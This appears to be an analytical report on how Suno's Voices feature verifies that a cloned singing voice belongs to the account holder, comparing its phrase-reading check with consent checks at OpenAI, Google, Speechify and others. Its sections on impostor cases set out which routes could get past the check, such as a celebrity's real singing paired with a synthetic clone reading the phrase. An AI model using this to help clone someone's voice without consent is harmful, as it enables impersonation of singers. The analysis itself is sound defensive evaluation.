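Retraining a speech model on songs can improve its accuracy, but the results vary widely. In JukeBox, retraining reduced the equal error rate only from 26.48% to 24.36%. *Quality-Aware Adversarial Ensemble for Singer Identification in 1960s Tamil Film Music* (Balakrishanan and Thayasivam, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. Without retraining, speech models identified the right singer only 2.1% of the time, about the same as guessing among the 48 singers. Retraining on the songs and combining five models raised accuracy to 96.2%, with an equal error rate of 2.0%.

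The difference probably arises because the 48 film singers were also in the training data, while the JukeBox test used singers the system had not been trained on, which is what Suno faces with each new user. The film-singer test also had only 52 clips.

Developing a system to match speech with singing requires recordings of the same people doing both, and these are scarce. *Domain Adaptation for Speaker Recognition in Singing and Spoken Voice* (2022) adds the singers' speech to JukeBox. Suno receives both kinds of recording every time an honest user completes the verification step. If it trains its check on these recordings, its error rates could be well below the published ones.

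Suno would also need to set its threshold on pairs of this kind. *Tutti* (2026) used a model trained on speech to compare clips of singing from about 10,000 songs. Three-second clips from the same verse averaged a similarity of 0.54, while clips from different songs averaged 0.28. Clips of one person speaking often score above 0.7. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread *Tutti* reports, a threshold of 0.7 would refuse about 80% of the same-verse pairs. *Tutti* used 0.4, which by the same estimate would refuse about 25% of the same-verse pairs and pass about 22% of the pairs from different songs.

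### Short clips and separated vocals

At a normal reading speed, an eight-word phrase lasts about three seconds. That is very little speech to judge a voice by. Averaged over their 18 systems, Shangguan and colleagues found these equal error rates on short clips of speech:

| Source of the clips | 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb, mostly English celebrity interviews | 31.2% | 4.7% |
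| CN-Celeb, Chinese media in many genres | 36.1% | 15.6% |

Three seconds of speech can be enough in good conditions, but a user who rushes through the phrase or starts speaking before the recording begins could lose a useful part of it. A longer reference recording can't fully make up for this, because the comparison still depends on the embedding of the phrase. Suno could ask for a longer phrase, but users would misread more words and find the step more annoying.

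The reference recording has a different weakness if it contains music. Suno then has to use stem separation before it can compare the voices, and anything left over from the music affects the embedding. Ng (2026), in *Line-Level Singer Diarization in Multi-Member Pop Songs*, measured how much this matters by having software group the lines of pop songs by singer. The score runs up to 1 for perfect grouping. On Japanese songs, one speech-trained model scored:

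- 0.800 with vocals from a standard separation tool
- 0.847 with a tool that also removed backing singers
- 0.871 with each singer's original studio recording, which had no music to remove

A second model, retrained on singing, did worse than the speech-trained model on separated vocals and equally well on the studio recordings. Separating the vocals is still much better than leaving the music in. On a set of K-pop songs, the speech-trained model scored 0.551 with the full mix and 0.641 after separation.

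Ng's task is harder than Suno's in one respect, because pop groups often choose members whose voices blend. The full system was less accurate on short clips, assigning 72% of all K-pop lines to the right singer but only 57% of those under 1.5 seconds.

Other voices in the room can also cause problems. In tests by Shangguan and colleagues on meeting recordings, the average error rate rose from 4.8% when speakers overlapped slightly to 17.6% when they overlapped heavily. A friend chatting in the background may therefore be worse for the voice check than a steady hum.

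### When Suno refuses an honest user

Suno advises reading the phrase again clearly in a quiet place, which can help with both checks. But rereading it will not fix a problem in the reference recording.

*How to Use Suno v5.5 Voices for Your Own AI Singing Voice*, by the vendor Sonilo, describes a small test of three kinds of recording. A clean a cappella passed verification. An old demo with light background music also worked, but the voice was unstable in some of the songs Suno made from it. A full mix, with the vocals buried under the music, failed. This agrees with Ng's results, but the test used one person's voice and one recording of each kind, so it doesn't show how often Suno refuses full mixes.

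The writer also found that recordings under 20 seconds did not pass. The voice check may not have been the reason, since Suno required uploads to be at least 30 seconds long at launch.

An old recording can be a problem even if it is clean. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* tested people's speech over time against a fixed threshold. The better of its two models rejected 5.19% of true speakers within a day of the first recording and 12.96% after a year or more. Suno lets users upload files of any age, so someone who uploads a demo from years ago may have a harder time than someone who sings a new sample.

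Some people are likely to have more trouble than others. *Speech After Gender* (2024) reports tests on people who can deliberately change their voices, including how masculine or feminine they sound. Two systems whose equal error rate was below 1% on a standard test had rates of 21.5% and 29.0% on these speakers. In JukeBox, even after retraining, the main system's error rate was 21.7% for singing in English and 33.6% for singing in other languages. Anyone whose singing voice is very different from their speaking voice could be refused repeatedly, because each new attempt has the same mismatch.

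Such a user can try to make the two recordings more alike by singing part of the sample at a low, comfortable pitch, which brings it closer to speech. Humming makes the sample less like speech. Mao and colleagues measured an error rate of 34.4%, no better than guessing by gender, when they used hummed references and spoken tests.

A user can also speak a few lines in the reference recording before singing. Mao and colleagues tried something similar by averaging the embeddings of a reading, a sung clip and a hummed clip from each person. This gave an error rate of 11.2% on spoken tests, compared with 20.6% for a sung reference alone. Nobody appears to have tested this with Suno, and the spoken lines might make the generated singing less accurate. If the user passes the check but the songs sound worse, they can trim the speech to a line or two and make a new profile.

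## What the verification can and cannot stop

The verification step shows that the singing and the spoken phrase match, but not who the speaker is. Suno has no earlier sample that it knows to be the subscriber's voice, and both recordings come from whoever is using the account.

A match at Suno links the singer to the person reading aloud, but doesn't identify either by name. A bank that recognizes customers by voice can link a caller to a named customer, because it can confirm the customer's identity by other means, record their voice, and compare later calls with that recording.

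The singer in the reference recording, the reader of the phrase and the account holder could be three different people. Suno's rules require them to be the same person, but the voice check only compares the singer with the reader. To cover the account holder, Suno has the user tick a box affirming that they have the rights to the voice. This gives Suno grounds to act against someone who lied, but it is unlikely to deter someone willing to take another person's voice.

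In the table, A is the account holder and B is someone else. The results are inferences from how the check works.

| Case | Singer | Reader | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | A | A | Usually passes |
| Someone else's a cappella | B | A | Usually fails |
| Someone else's a cappella and an old recording of them talking | B | B, with the wrong words | Fails |
| A relative's a cappella | B | A, who sounds like B | Uncertain |
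| An impressionist's own singing | A, imitating B | A | Usually passes |
| Someone helps with another person's account | B | B | Usually passes |
| Synthetic speech in the singer's voice | B | A machine imitating B | Unknown, could pass |

### Someone else's singing

A music producer might upload an a cappella from a singer they once worked with, then read the phrase themselves. The check handles this case best, because the producer says the right words in a voice that doesn't match the recording. Suno will still accept some of these attempts by mistake.

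Those mistakes are more likely when two people sound alike. A baritone has a better chance of passing with another baritone's vocal than with a soprano's. Someone who wants a particular famous voice is therefore unlikely to get it through a mistaken match. The risk is greater among collaborators with similar voices, who may also have clean, unaccompanied recordings of each other.

The producer might also have an old voice message from the singer, but the word check should stop them from using it in place of the requested phrase. How well this works depends on how unpredictable the phrases are, and Suno does not say how it composes them. If it drew eight words at random from a list of 1,000, there would be 10²⁴ possible phrases. If it used a fixed list of 500 sentences, a recording of the singer reading one of them would match one request in 500. Even a fixed list would rule out most old recordings,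 because few of them would contain one of Suno's sentences.

### Relatives and impressionists

Close relatives are harder to tell apart by voice than strangers, because they often have similarly shaped throats and mouths, and many grew up with the same accent. Identical twins are the hardest to tell apart. If Suno uses a loose threshold so that honest users can match their speech to their singing, a sibling is also more likely to pass the check.

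The switch from singing to speech may offer some protection against a relative with a similar voice, because in JVS-MuSiC, how alike two people sounded when singing was only weakly correlated with how alike they sounded when speaking. But that comparison covered pairs of singers in general, and Suno has published no results for relatives.

An impressionist could try to read the phrase in a star's voice so that it matches the star's real singing. People often recognize an impression by the star's accent, timing and favorite phrases. Speaker embeddings depend more on average pitch and voice quality, so an impression that people recognize might still fail the check.

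An impressionist who both sings the reference recording and reads for the check does not need to fool it, because both recordings are of the account holder. Suno makes a profile of that person's voice, but the profile may still sound like the star they imitated when singing.

Comparing recordings cannot determine whether the impressionist can then legally release the songs. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), long before voice cloning, a US federal appeals court let Bette Midler pursue a claim over a car advertisement in which one of her former backing singers imitated her voice.

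### Reading the phrase for someone else

A songwriter who cannot sing might ask a friend to record a verse and read the phrase. The check should pass, because the same person did both, and the friend's voice profile would then be in the songwriter's account. Shulman promises that "only you" can make new songs with a voice, but here "you" would be the songwriter rather than the friend whose voice it is.

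Suno's rules forbid this arrangement even if the friend agrees. A passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* limits users to their own voice and lets Suno remove a voice it decides is someone else's. But Suno would have trouble noticing, because nothing in the two recordings looks wrong.

Even in this case, the phrase shows that the friend recently took part, unless the speech is synthetic. If Suno didn't require the phrase, the songwriter could use an old demo without the friend knowing.

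Someone can take part in the verification without giving informed consent. The sample phrase about harmonies and joyful melodies, for instance, does not mention voice cloning, so a person could read it aloud as a favor without learning what it was for.

The verification has a similar gap after Suno approves a voice. Anyone who can log in to the account, such as a family member who knows the password or someone who stole it, can probably make songs with that voice. In its how-to article, Suno tells users to select a saved voice from the list for later songs and does not mention another check.

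### Synthetic speech in the singer's voice

The most serious objection to the check is that existing AI models of celebrity voices might be able to fool it. O'Brien (2026) suggested this in *Suno leans into customization with v5.5*, published in The Verge soon after the March launch. A voice-cloning system can speak any words it is given, including a random phrase.

O'Brien did not report trying this. No one appears to have published a test of Voices with synthetic speech, or documented a case of someone using the feature to clone another person's voice. This is only weak evidence that the check works, because the feature is eight months old, voice profiles are private, and anyone who got past the check would have good reason to keep quiet.

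The objection is plausible because developers of cloning systems commonly use speaker embeddings to measure how closely a synthetic voice resembles the real one, and Suno's check probably uses them too. A clone that scores well in development would therefore tend to score well on Suno's check.

It does not have to convince the person's friends, who might notice an odd rhythm or a misplaced pause.

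A Vice reporter used a clone of their own voice to pass their bank's voice check and get into their account. That was one successful attempt against a different company's system, so it does not show how often clones pass such checks, at Suno or elsewhere.

To measure that, researchers need to test a speaker verification system on pairs of a real recording and a clone of the same person's voice. The system's acceptance rate for clones can be far higher than its ordinary false acceptance rate. The published experiments on matching speech with singing used only real recordings, so their error rates do not show how well Suno resists clones.

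Raising the threshold would not solve the problem of clones passing the check. If a clone scores about as well as the person it imitates, any threshold high enough to reject most clones would also reject most honest users. Suno has particularly little room to raise its threshold, because the difference between singing and speech already lowers honest users' scores.

A short time limit on the phrase has also become less useful, because current software can generate a sentence in seconds.

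### Detecting synthetic speech and singing

A service can add a second system that classifies speech as human or machine-generated. Developers train this detector on many real and synthetic clips to pick out traces that speech generators leave in the sound, such as unnaturally smooth changes between frequencies or faint patterns at high pitches. Unlike speaker verification, this doesn't require knowing whose voice it is.

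Synthetic speech detectors are generally less reliable when a new generator leaves traces unlike those in their training data, so developers have to keep retraining them. Phone microphones, background noise and audio compression can also hide the traces, and a phrase of about three seconds contains few of them.

This example uses invented rates to show what a detector could add. Suppose the voice check accepts 80% of 1,000 impostors who use clones and refuses 3% of 100,000 honest users. The detector misses 10% of the clones that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the honest users.

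| System | Clones accepted | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Voice check alone | 800 | 3,000 |
| Voice check and detector | 80 | 4,940 |
| The same, with a new generator whose clones the detector misses half the time | 400 | 4,940 |

In the second row, the detector stops nine-tenths of the clones but also refuses 1,940 more honest users. In the third, it refuses just as many honest users but stops far fewer clones. A company that tests its detector only on familiar generators could therefore think it has the protection shown in the second row when it has only the protection shown in the third.

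Detecting synthetic singing is a separate problem. Singers hold sounds longer than speakers do, and producers add pitch correction, echo and extra layers of the same voice. This processing can make real singing look artificial to a detector or hide signs of synthesis. Stem separation also leaves traces. If Suno refused every reference recording that showed signs of machine processing, it would turn away many people who had uploaded an ordinary demo.

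A detector for synthetic singing would also miss the case O'Brien described, because the impostor could use a celebrity's real singing as the reference recording and fake only the spoken phrase. To catch that, Suno would need a detector for synthetic speech.

Suno does not say whether it has one. In June, Brody wrote that the company was building impersonation detection (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards*). Wieduwilt does not explain whether the detection would examine the verification phrase, finished songs or account names.

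### Safeguards before and after a clone exists

Suno has several other safeguards that take effect at different times. Early ones can prevent someone from making a voice profile, but late ones can only limit the damage, because people may already have heard or copied the song.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of uploaded audio | Before a profile exists | A recording similar to one in a database |
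| Verification phrase | Before a profile exists | The wrong words or a different voice |
| Limits on artist names | Before a song exists | A famous name in the request |
| Reports to Suno | After someone notices a problem | A complaint |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | After a song leaves Suno | A song made with Suno |
| Claims to a streaming service | After release | A claim by the artist or their representative |

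Suno's download limits also apply only after a song has been made. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Shulman (2026) said in August that the limits would make it harder to distribute songs in bulk. They do little to stop a single fake, because one download is enough to release it.

### Screening uploaded recordings

Suno uses outside companies, including Audible Magic and Musixmatch, to screen uploaded audio and lyrics, according to Shulman. Wieduwilt reports that Brody's June post also named ACRCloud.

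Audio screening usually relies on fingerprints, which are compact summaries of recordings. The software finds the strongest frequencies at many moments in a song and stores the pattern they make. When someone uploads audio, it computes the same kind of pattern and searches a database for a match. This can identify a recording in the database from a few seconds of sound, even with some noise.

A fingerprint identifies a recording, so if a famous singer records a new verse, it will match no fingerprint in the database, even though the voice is the same. A speaker embedding describes the voice.

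The two checks can therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Screening could still stop someone who uploads a star's hit, even if they have a convincing clone of the star's voice for the phrase. A collaborator's unreleased demo is unlikely to be in any database, so only the voice check can protect it. Neither check offers much protection against someone who has both an unreleased recording and a good clone. Lesser-known singers are at a disadvantage because less of their work is likely to be in the databases.

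Suno says it screens uploaded audio, but it does not say whether it treats reference recordings for Voices differently, or whether it can recognize a vocal after someone has removed the music.

According to heise online's *Suno*, The Verge tested Suno's screening this spring and found it unreliable, with some lesser-known songs passing and apparently no check at export. The Verge tested copies of songs rather than voice profiles, but the result suggests that screening does not reliably catch what the voice check misses.

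Singers may eventually be able to protect their recordings before anyone uploads them. Binghamton University and the startup Cauth AI developed My Music My Choice, a tool that makes tiny changes to a song's waveform. People hear no difference, but when a voice-cloning system tries to copy the vocal, it produces distorted noise. The researchers tested the tool on 150 tracks in several genres and plan larger tests.

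The tool cannot protect copies already in circulation. To help against misuse of Voices, its changes would also have to survive Suno's stem separation and work on Suno's own models. The university does not report testing either condition.

### Prompts that name an artist

Suno also tries to avoid producing famous voices on request. An older Suno help article warned that songs might not generate if they included the names of well-known artists. In August, Shulman said Suno instead removes the name and redirects the request toward a description of the music. Brody told Axios in September that the company still blocks direct requests for a known artist's likeness.

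Shulman says Suno also leaves artist names out of the labels on its training music, so that its models do not learn to connect a name with a sound.

These measures have little effect on someone who already has a voice profile, because the profile supplies the voice and the user does not need to type a name. They do protect against a route that bypasses Voices and its verification.

Musicians say this route is still open. In September, Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other musicians filed a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts. They allege that entering "Jason Isbell" produced a country-style song called "Paper Bell" with vocals that imitated Isbell's, according to Houghton's (2026) *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it*. The plaintiffs contend that Suno captured measurements of their voices without consent and that entering an artist's name retrieves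 them. Suno disputes the claims and says it blocks such prompts.

Elvis Presley's estate and music rights holders sued Suno in a California court on 6 November over copyright and the use of Presley's name, image and likeness (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). They allege that Suno produced an Elvis-like vocal as recently as October from lyrics containing Presley's name (Costa, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). If so, a filter that looked only at the style description would have missed the name. In response, Suno pointed to its prompt restrictions and its screening of audio and lyrics.

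Suno has also told the court in the Isbell case that artist names in prompts are shorthand for a genre, Costa reports. It asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects using an artist's name to describe a style (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*).

The allegations reported in the two cases concern prompts and lyrics, not voice profiles, so they are not evidence that anyone has fooled the verification step. If they are true, however, a person who wants an imitation of a star may have no reason to fool it.

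### Reporting a voice or a song

People can report a voice in the app, according to Suno's Voices FAQ. Since profiles are private, most people will learn of a misused voice only when they hear it in a song. Someone who misuses a voice but keeps the songs to themselves, or sends them only to friends, may never be caught.

Suno's options for reporting a song may not fit a singer's complaint that it uses their voice. *Report a Song*, in a version from two months before Voices launched, lists three: a bug, inappropriate content and copyright infringement. If the song is newly written, the singer may own no copyright in the song, so "inappropriate content" would be the closest choice.

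Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) prohibit using a real person's voice without permission. Suno says it finds violations through automated systems, user reports and its moderators. It can remove content, warn the user, or suspend or permanently ban the account, and users can appeal. According to Shulman, it may also report serious cases to the authorities.

Rights holders can also send takedown requests, according to Suno's *Safety Center*. Suno can remove a voice profile to stop its owner from making more songs with it, but it cannot retrieve songs that people have already downloaded.

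If someone complains that a profile uses their voice and the account holder denies it, moderators also can't tell who is right from the fact that the verification recordings match. The recordings would match if the complaint were false, but also if the spoken phrase was synthetic. Suno could, for example, ask both people to read a new phrase on a video call, but it does not describe how it settles such disputes.

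### Watermarks and streaming services

In August, Shulman said that Suno would start to watermark and fingerprint its audio within weeks, so that services distributing the songs could deal with fraud and other abuse more easily. A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that software can detect but listeners should not hear.

Suno has not published its design. In one classic method, the service adds a very quiet pattern *w*, made of +1s and −1s in a secret random order, to the music *x*:

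*y = x + a × w*

Here *y* is the finished audio and *a* is the strength of the watermark. To find the watermark, the detector multiplies each sample of the audio by the matching value in the pattern and averages the results. The music contributes positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel, while the watermark always contributes *a*.

Suppose the music has a typical level of 1 and the watermark a strength of 0.01. CD-quality audio has 44,100 samples a second. If the samples were independent, the leftover from the music would typically be about 0.005 after one second, half the size of the watermark. After ten seconds it would be about 0.0015, and the watermark would stand out clearly. Music is less random than this assumes, and copying or editing a song can weaken the pattern, so practical systems use more elaborate methods. They also benefit from longer clips.

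Fingerprinting can serve the same purpose without changing the sound. Suno could store fingerprints of the songs it generates, and a streaming service could compare new uploads with them.

Either tool can show that a song came from Suno, but not, on its own, whether the singer agreed to it, because songs made with stolen voices also come from Suno. A watermark could also carry a code that identifies the account, which would help an investigation, but Suno does not say whether its watermark will do this.

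It is also unclear whether the watermarks are in use. In the v6 launch post on 9 September, about five weeks after the announcement, Shulman mentioned new safeguards for screening uploads and showing how people use AI in music, but not watermarks. Songs that users downloaded before watermarking began, including those from the first months of Voices, would not have a watermark.

Once a song is on a streaming service, the singer whose voice it imitates may have to report it. Spotify requires a claim from the artist or someone acting for them because it cannot tell whether the use of a voice is an approved collaboration, according to its *Music that impersonates another artist's voice*. It also makes exceptions for certain kinds of parody. A star's fans and lawyers will probably notice an imitation, but an amateur whose former bandmate cloned their voice has to come across the song by chance.

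## How other voice-cloning services check consent

Suno only lets users clone their own voice. Companies that clone speech often let a customer clone someone else's voice too, such as a hired voice actor's, if that person agrees. The evidence of agreement they ask for varies widely. Some only have the customer tick a box, while others record the speaker agreeing and compare that recording with the voice sample.

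### Ticked boxes

The simplest check is self-attestation, in which the customer declares that they have the right to clone a voice. This is quick and costs the company almost nothing, but it doesn't verify whose voice is in the recording.

In March 2025, the US nonprofit Consumer Reports found that four of six voice-cloning companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Descript and Resemble AI were the exceptions, according to Gülen's 2025 article *Consumer Reports* on the news site Dataconomy. The other four mostly relied on the customer's word.

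Consumer Reports later told a Senate subcommittee that the basic steps included having users read a script stating their consent and collecting information that identifies the customer. Dataconomy's article also says that five of the six products had safeguards a user could bypass, so at least one of the two better companies seems to have had a check that didn't always work.

The news outlet Proof reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after examining eight platforms. Senator Maggie Hassan cited both investigations in letters from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) asking voice-cloning companies how they confirm a speaker's consent. The letters went to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). None of the four appears to have published an answer.

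At least one of the six companies has changed its check since the assessment, but self-attestation is still in use. The terms of the French AI company Mistral forbid cloning a voice without explicit consent, but the example in its documentation creates a voice from only a name and an audio sample.

### The complaint about Speechify

On 27 July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, which makes text-to-speech software. Students at UCLA Law School prepared the complaint and tested Speechify's products, including Speechify Studio, whose plans with voice cloning start at $19 a month.

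Speechify Studio told users to read a script aloud, enter a name and confirm that they had the right to the voice. But the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that Studio accepted a recording that did not match the script. The testers cloned the voices of a public figure, whose voice Speechify had not licensed, and a private individual. They also had a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting in the primary.

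The complaint argues that the practice is legally unfair, because the people whose voices are cloned are often not customers and have no way to avoid the harm, while better checks are affordable. It also argues that the script is deceptive, because anyone who sees it will assume that the software checks the reading. By that reasoning, an unenforced spoken check may be worse than a tick box, because people trust the spoken check more.

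These are allegations, and Speechify does not appear to have responded publicly. The complaint says the company also did not answer Consumer Reports' questions for the earlier assessment.

### A fixed statement of consent

OpenAI lets some business customers create a custom voice from two recordings. One is a sample of up to 60 seconds, which the model imitates. In the other, the speaker reads a set sentence declaring that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages and rejects any reading that differs from it. It also rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers.

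Matching the voices is easier for OpenAI than for Suno because both recordings are speech. OpenAI's English sentence is also longer, at 21 words, and takes about eight seconds to read, compared with about three for the sample Suno phrase. These differences probably let OpenAI set a stricter threshold than Suno without refusing as many honest speakers.

This check is weak because everyone reads the same sentence. Old interviews won't contain it, but once a voice actor has recorded it, that file has the right words and the right voice for any later check. OpenAI even lets a customer reuse one consent recording for several voices by the same actor. This is convenient if the first attempt sounds poor, but it means a valid recording doesn't show that the actor knows about the latest voice.

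The sentence also names OpenAI, but not the company that will use the voice, and it doesn't specify what the voice will say. Microsoft has a similar check for its personal voice feature. The speaker records a statement acknowledging that Microsoft's customer creates and uses their voice, and Microsoft also uses the recording to verify that the speaker is the person in the voice samples.

Google added cloning to its Gemini speech models in September 2026. The customer supplies a 30-second sample and a recording of the voice's owner giving verbal consent, and Google checks that the two voices match (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* also lists both recordings as required, but doesn't specify whether the wording of the consent changes each time. If the wording stays the same, Google's check has the same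 weakness as OpenAI's.

Google also adds an inaudible watermark, SynthID, to every clip. Clips in a cloned voice also carry C2PA content credentials, a signed record of where a file came from. Both can help someone identify a clone later, but they don't prevent cloning.

### A new phrase each time

Speechify now has a check for developers that closely resembles Suno's. Until this year, a developer could clone a voice through Speechify's API, which lets other software use its models, by sending the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the speaker must now read aloud a single-use phrase that Speechify generates and that expires quickly. Speechify transcribes the reading and compares it with the phrase.

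Speechify also compares the reader's voice with the sample. According to its API changelog, an account holder could otherwise read the phrase on the speaker's behalf. The check returns different errors for wrong words and for a different voice. This helps honest users, because rereading the phrase can fix a misread word but not a mismatch between the recordings.

On 23 September, Speechify switched off the old method for every developer. It normally gives them 12 months to adapt, but it moved faster this time because the unverified method was a "safety liability", according to its *Voice Cloning API* guide. Voices that developers had already cloned still work, including any made without the speaker's agreement.

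The new method came with an API version dated 13 September, about seven weeks after the complaint, but Speechify doesn't mention the complaint in its notices. The method applies to the API and the Console, a website where developers can clone voices without writing code. It is unclear whether Speechify Studio, the product the students tested, has changed too.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, combined the two ideas in a free demonstration. In Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), the "voice consent gate" works like this:

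1. A language model writes two new sentences. One states consent and names the cloning model, and the other is about an everyday topic such as the weather.
2. The speaker reads both aloud.
3. Speech recognition checks the words.
4. If they match, the cloning model learns the voice from that same recording.

The everyday sentence is there to give the cloning model a wider range of vowels and consonants. The last step removes the need to compare voices, because the same recording is used for both consent and cloning, so nobody can consent in their own voice and then clone somebody else's. It also makes cheating less rewarding, since a person who can already fake the sentences in someone's voice must have a clone of that voice.

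Suno could not directly copy the method of cloning a voice from the spoken consent sentence, because that recording contains no singing. It would have to ask users to sing a new line and build the profile from that, which would rule out the longer and better recordings that Suno recommends. Hugging Face has the same difficulty with a version of its consent gate that clones from uploaded files. Reading the consent sentence doesn't show that the files contain the same voice, unless the developer adds a comparison.

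The demonstration acknowledges that it is "not foolproof", because other software could generate the sentence. It recommends accepting only live audio from a microphone and suggests adding voice comparison later.

### The difference a spoken statement makes

The table compares the main services. ElevenLabs' row describes the product Consumer Reports assessed in 2025.

| Service | What the speaker records | What the service compares | Does the speaker state consent? | What it can miss |
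|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Singing and a random phrase | Words with the phrase, and voice with the singing | No | A reader who doesn't know the purpose |
| OpenAI | Speech and a fixed statement | Words with the statement, and voice with the sample | Yes | Reuse of an old consent recording |
| Google | Speech and a consent recording | Voice with the sample | Yes | Synthetic speech |
| Speechify API | Speech and a single-use phrase | Words with the phrase, and voice with the sample | Its cloning guides don't show the wording | Voices cloned before the change |
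| Hugging Face's gate | Two new sentences | Words with the sentences | Yes | Synthetic speech |
| ElevenLabs | Speech | No consent recording to compare | No, the customer attests to it | A false declaration |

Suno's published steps include a random phrase but no spoken statement of consent. The user consents separately by ticking a box. This makes little practical difference for someone cloning their own voice, because they know what the phrase is for and have already ticked the box themselves.

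If someone reads the phrase as a favor to the account holder, a sentence such as "I consent to Suno cloning my voice" would make the purpose much harder to hide. One commenter on Hugging Face's post made the same point, noting that strangers sometimes ask people for odd voice recordings and that it is hard to trick anyone with a request that spells out the consent.

A spoken statement of consent is also better evidence for the account holder if a singer later complains about a profile, because it records the singer agreeing to cloning. A matching recording of an unrelated phrase shows only that the singer probably took part, not what they thought they were doing.

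But the statement does little to stop a determined impostor, since voice-cloning software can generate the words "I consent" and a person with a similar voice can lie.

Suno could get both benefits by putting a consent statement and some random words in one phrase, as Hugging Face does. Hugging Face recommends about 20 words for the consent sentence. Reading that aloud at a normal speed takes seven or eight seconds, so Suno would also have more than twice as much speech to compare with the singing. But users would have more words to misread.

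### Lists of blocked voices

A company can block certain people's voices without those people taking part. It stores information about the voices and refuses any sample that matches one of them. ElevenLabs calls these "no-go voices" and introduced them in 2024, after someone used its tools to make a robocall imitating Joe Biden.

404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that in 2024 its journalists could still clone Biden, and celebrities such as Taylor Swift, on an account that cost $1 a month. This is weak evidence about the present system. In the letter, Hassan asks ElevenLabs what share of attempts to clone a no-go voice it now stops, and how many it has discovered only afterwards. Those figures would show how well the list works.

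There is a statistical reason why such lists are hard to get right. If ElevenLabs compares speaker embeddings, as a verification system would, it has to compare each sample with every voice on the list, and each comparison is another chance for a false match. If the chance of a false match is *p* for each of *n* listed voices, and the comparisons are independent, then:

*chance of refusing an innocent customer = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

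If each comparison has a false match rate of 0.1%, checking customers against a list of 100 voices would wrongly stop 9.5% of them, and a list of 1,000 would wrongly stop 63%. To wrongly stop only about 1% of customers with a list of 1,000, the company would need a false match rate of 0.001%. A threshold that strict would also let through many real recordings of the people on the list, especially noisy or unusual ones.

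A blocked list is therefore most practical for a small number of people at high risk, such as presidential candidates. It doesn't protect a session singer or a former bandmate. It could still help Suno, because Suno's voice check is most likely to fail when someone uses a convincing clone of a famous voice to read the phrase, and Suno could build a list from the many recordings of famous singers. But the list would also block honest users who sound like a star, and they might have no way to change the result.

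### Identity checks and manual approval

Companies can also check the customer. OpenAI limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers and allows each organization up to 20 such voices. Customers have to contact its sales team, which can ask who they are and what the voice is for. The complaint about Speechify lists phone verification and identity documents among the affordable options, and contrasts them with an account that requires only an email address.

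A customer could prove their identity and then upload someone else's voice, because a passport has no recording of its owner's voice. The identity check still gives victims and investigators a real person to pursue, which should deter people who would lie on a form that nobody checks. A live video call could connect a face, a document and a voice, although software can now imitate faces as well.

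Sales approval suits a product with a small number of business customers. It would be impractical for Suno, which has more than 2 million subscribers and offers a free trial of Voices. At five minutes per voice, reviewing 100,000 voices would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people.

Reviewing only the refusals would take much less time. Under the middle threshold in the earlier example, the automatic check refused about 4,000 of 101,000 people, and reviewing them would take about 330 hours. Suno could use these reviews to approve honest users whose speech and singing are too different for the check to match. However, every impostor the check had caught would also get a second chance with a human reviewer.

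### Effort, cost, privacy and resistance to deception

A tick box is the easiest consent check for honest users and the most private, since the company collects nothing about the speaker beyond the voice sample. It may be enough for a tool that makes poor imitations, or one used by a small group of known colleagues. It is a weak choice for a public service with realistic voices, because it relies entirely on the honesty of the person it is meant to control.

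Reading a sentence aloud takes less than a minute and needs only ordinary speech recognition and speaker verification, so the cost per voice is low. Of the methods here, it gives the most protection for the effort. A fixed statement suits professional work, where an actor records consent once and the customer keeps it with the contract. A new phrase is better for the public, because an old recording of someone's voice won't contain it.

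A spoken check creates another sensitive recording. According to its *Voice Cloning* guide, Speechify keeps the consent recording with the voice as evidence in case anyone questions the clone. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option, for customers who don't want it to store their data, doesn't work with voice creation. Google reduces the problem by deleting a saved voice after a year without use. It also offers a version that the customer stores and that expires after seven days.

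Requiring identity documents is even more intrusive. A leaked document and a leaked voice sample together would be valuable to a scammer, so collecting both could expose honest users to the kind of fraud the check is supposed to prevent. Ordinary users don't have to do anything for a blocked list, but the company has to hold voice data on people who may never have used its service.

The most useful addition to Voices would probably be consent wording in the random phrase, which would take users a few more seconds and require no new data. It would not make the check harder to fool with synthetic speech. Speechify's Console requires a working microphone for the phrase even when the customer has uploaded the sample, and Suno also has users read aloud on the spot, but using a microphone does not prove that the sound comes from a person.

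## Who controls an approved voice and its data

After Suno approves a voice, only the account holder can start new songs with it. But other users can often remix a finished song that contains the voice, and Suno gets broad rights over the recordings, including the right to train its models on them.

### Remixes and covers

The voice profile is private, but the subscriber's voice can still appear in other users' songs. According to Suno's Voices FAQ, this can happen if the subscriber publishes a song or shares a direct link to it, and allows remixing, because other users can then remix or cover it.

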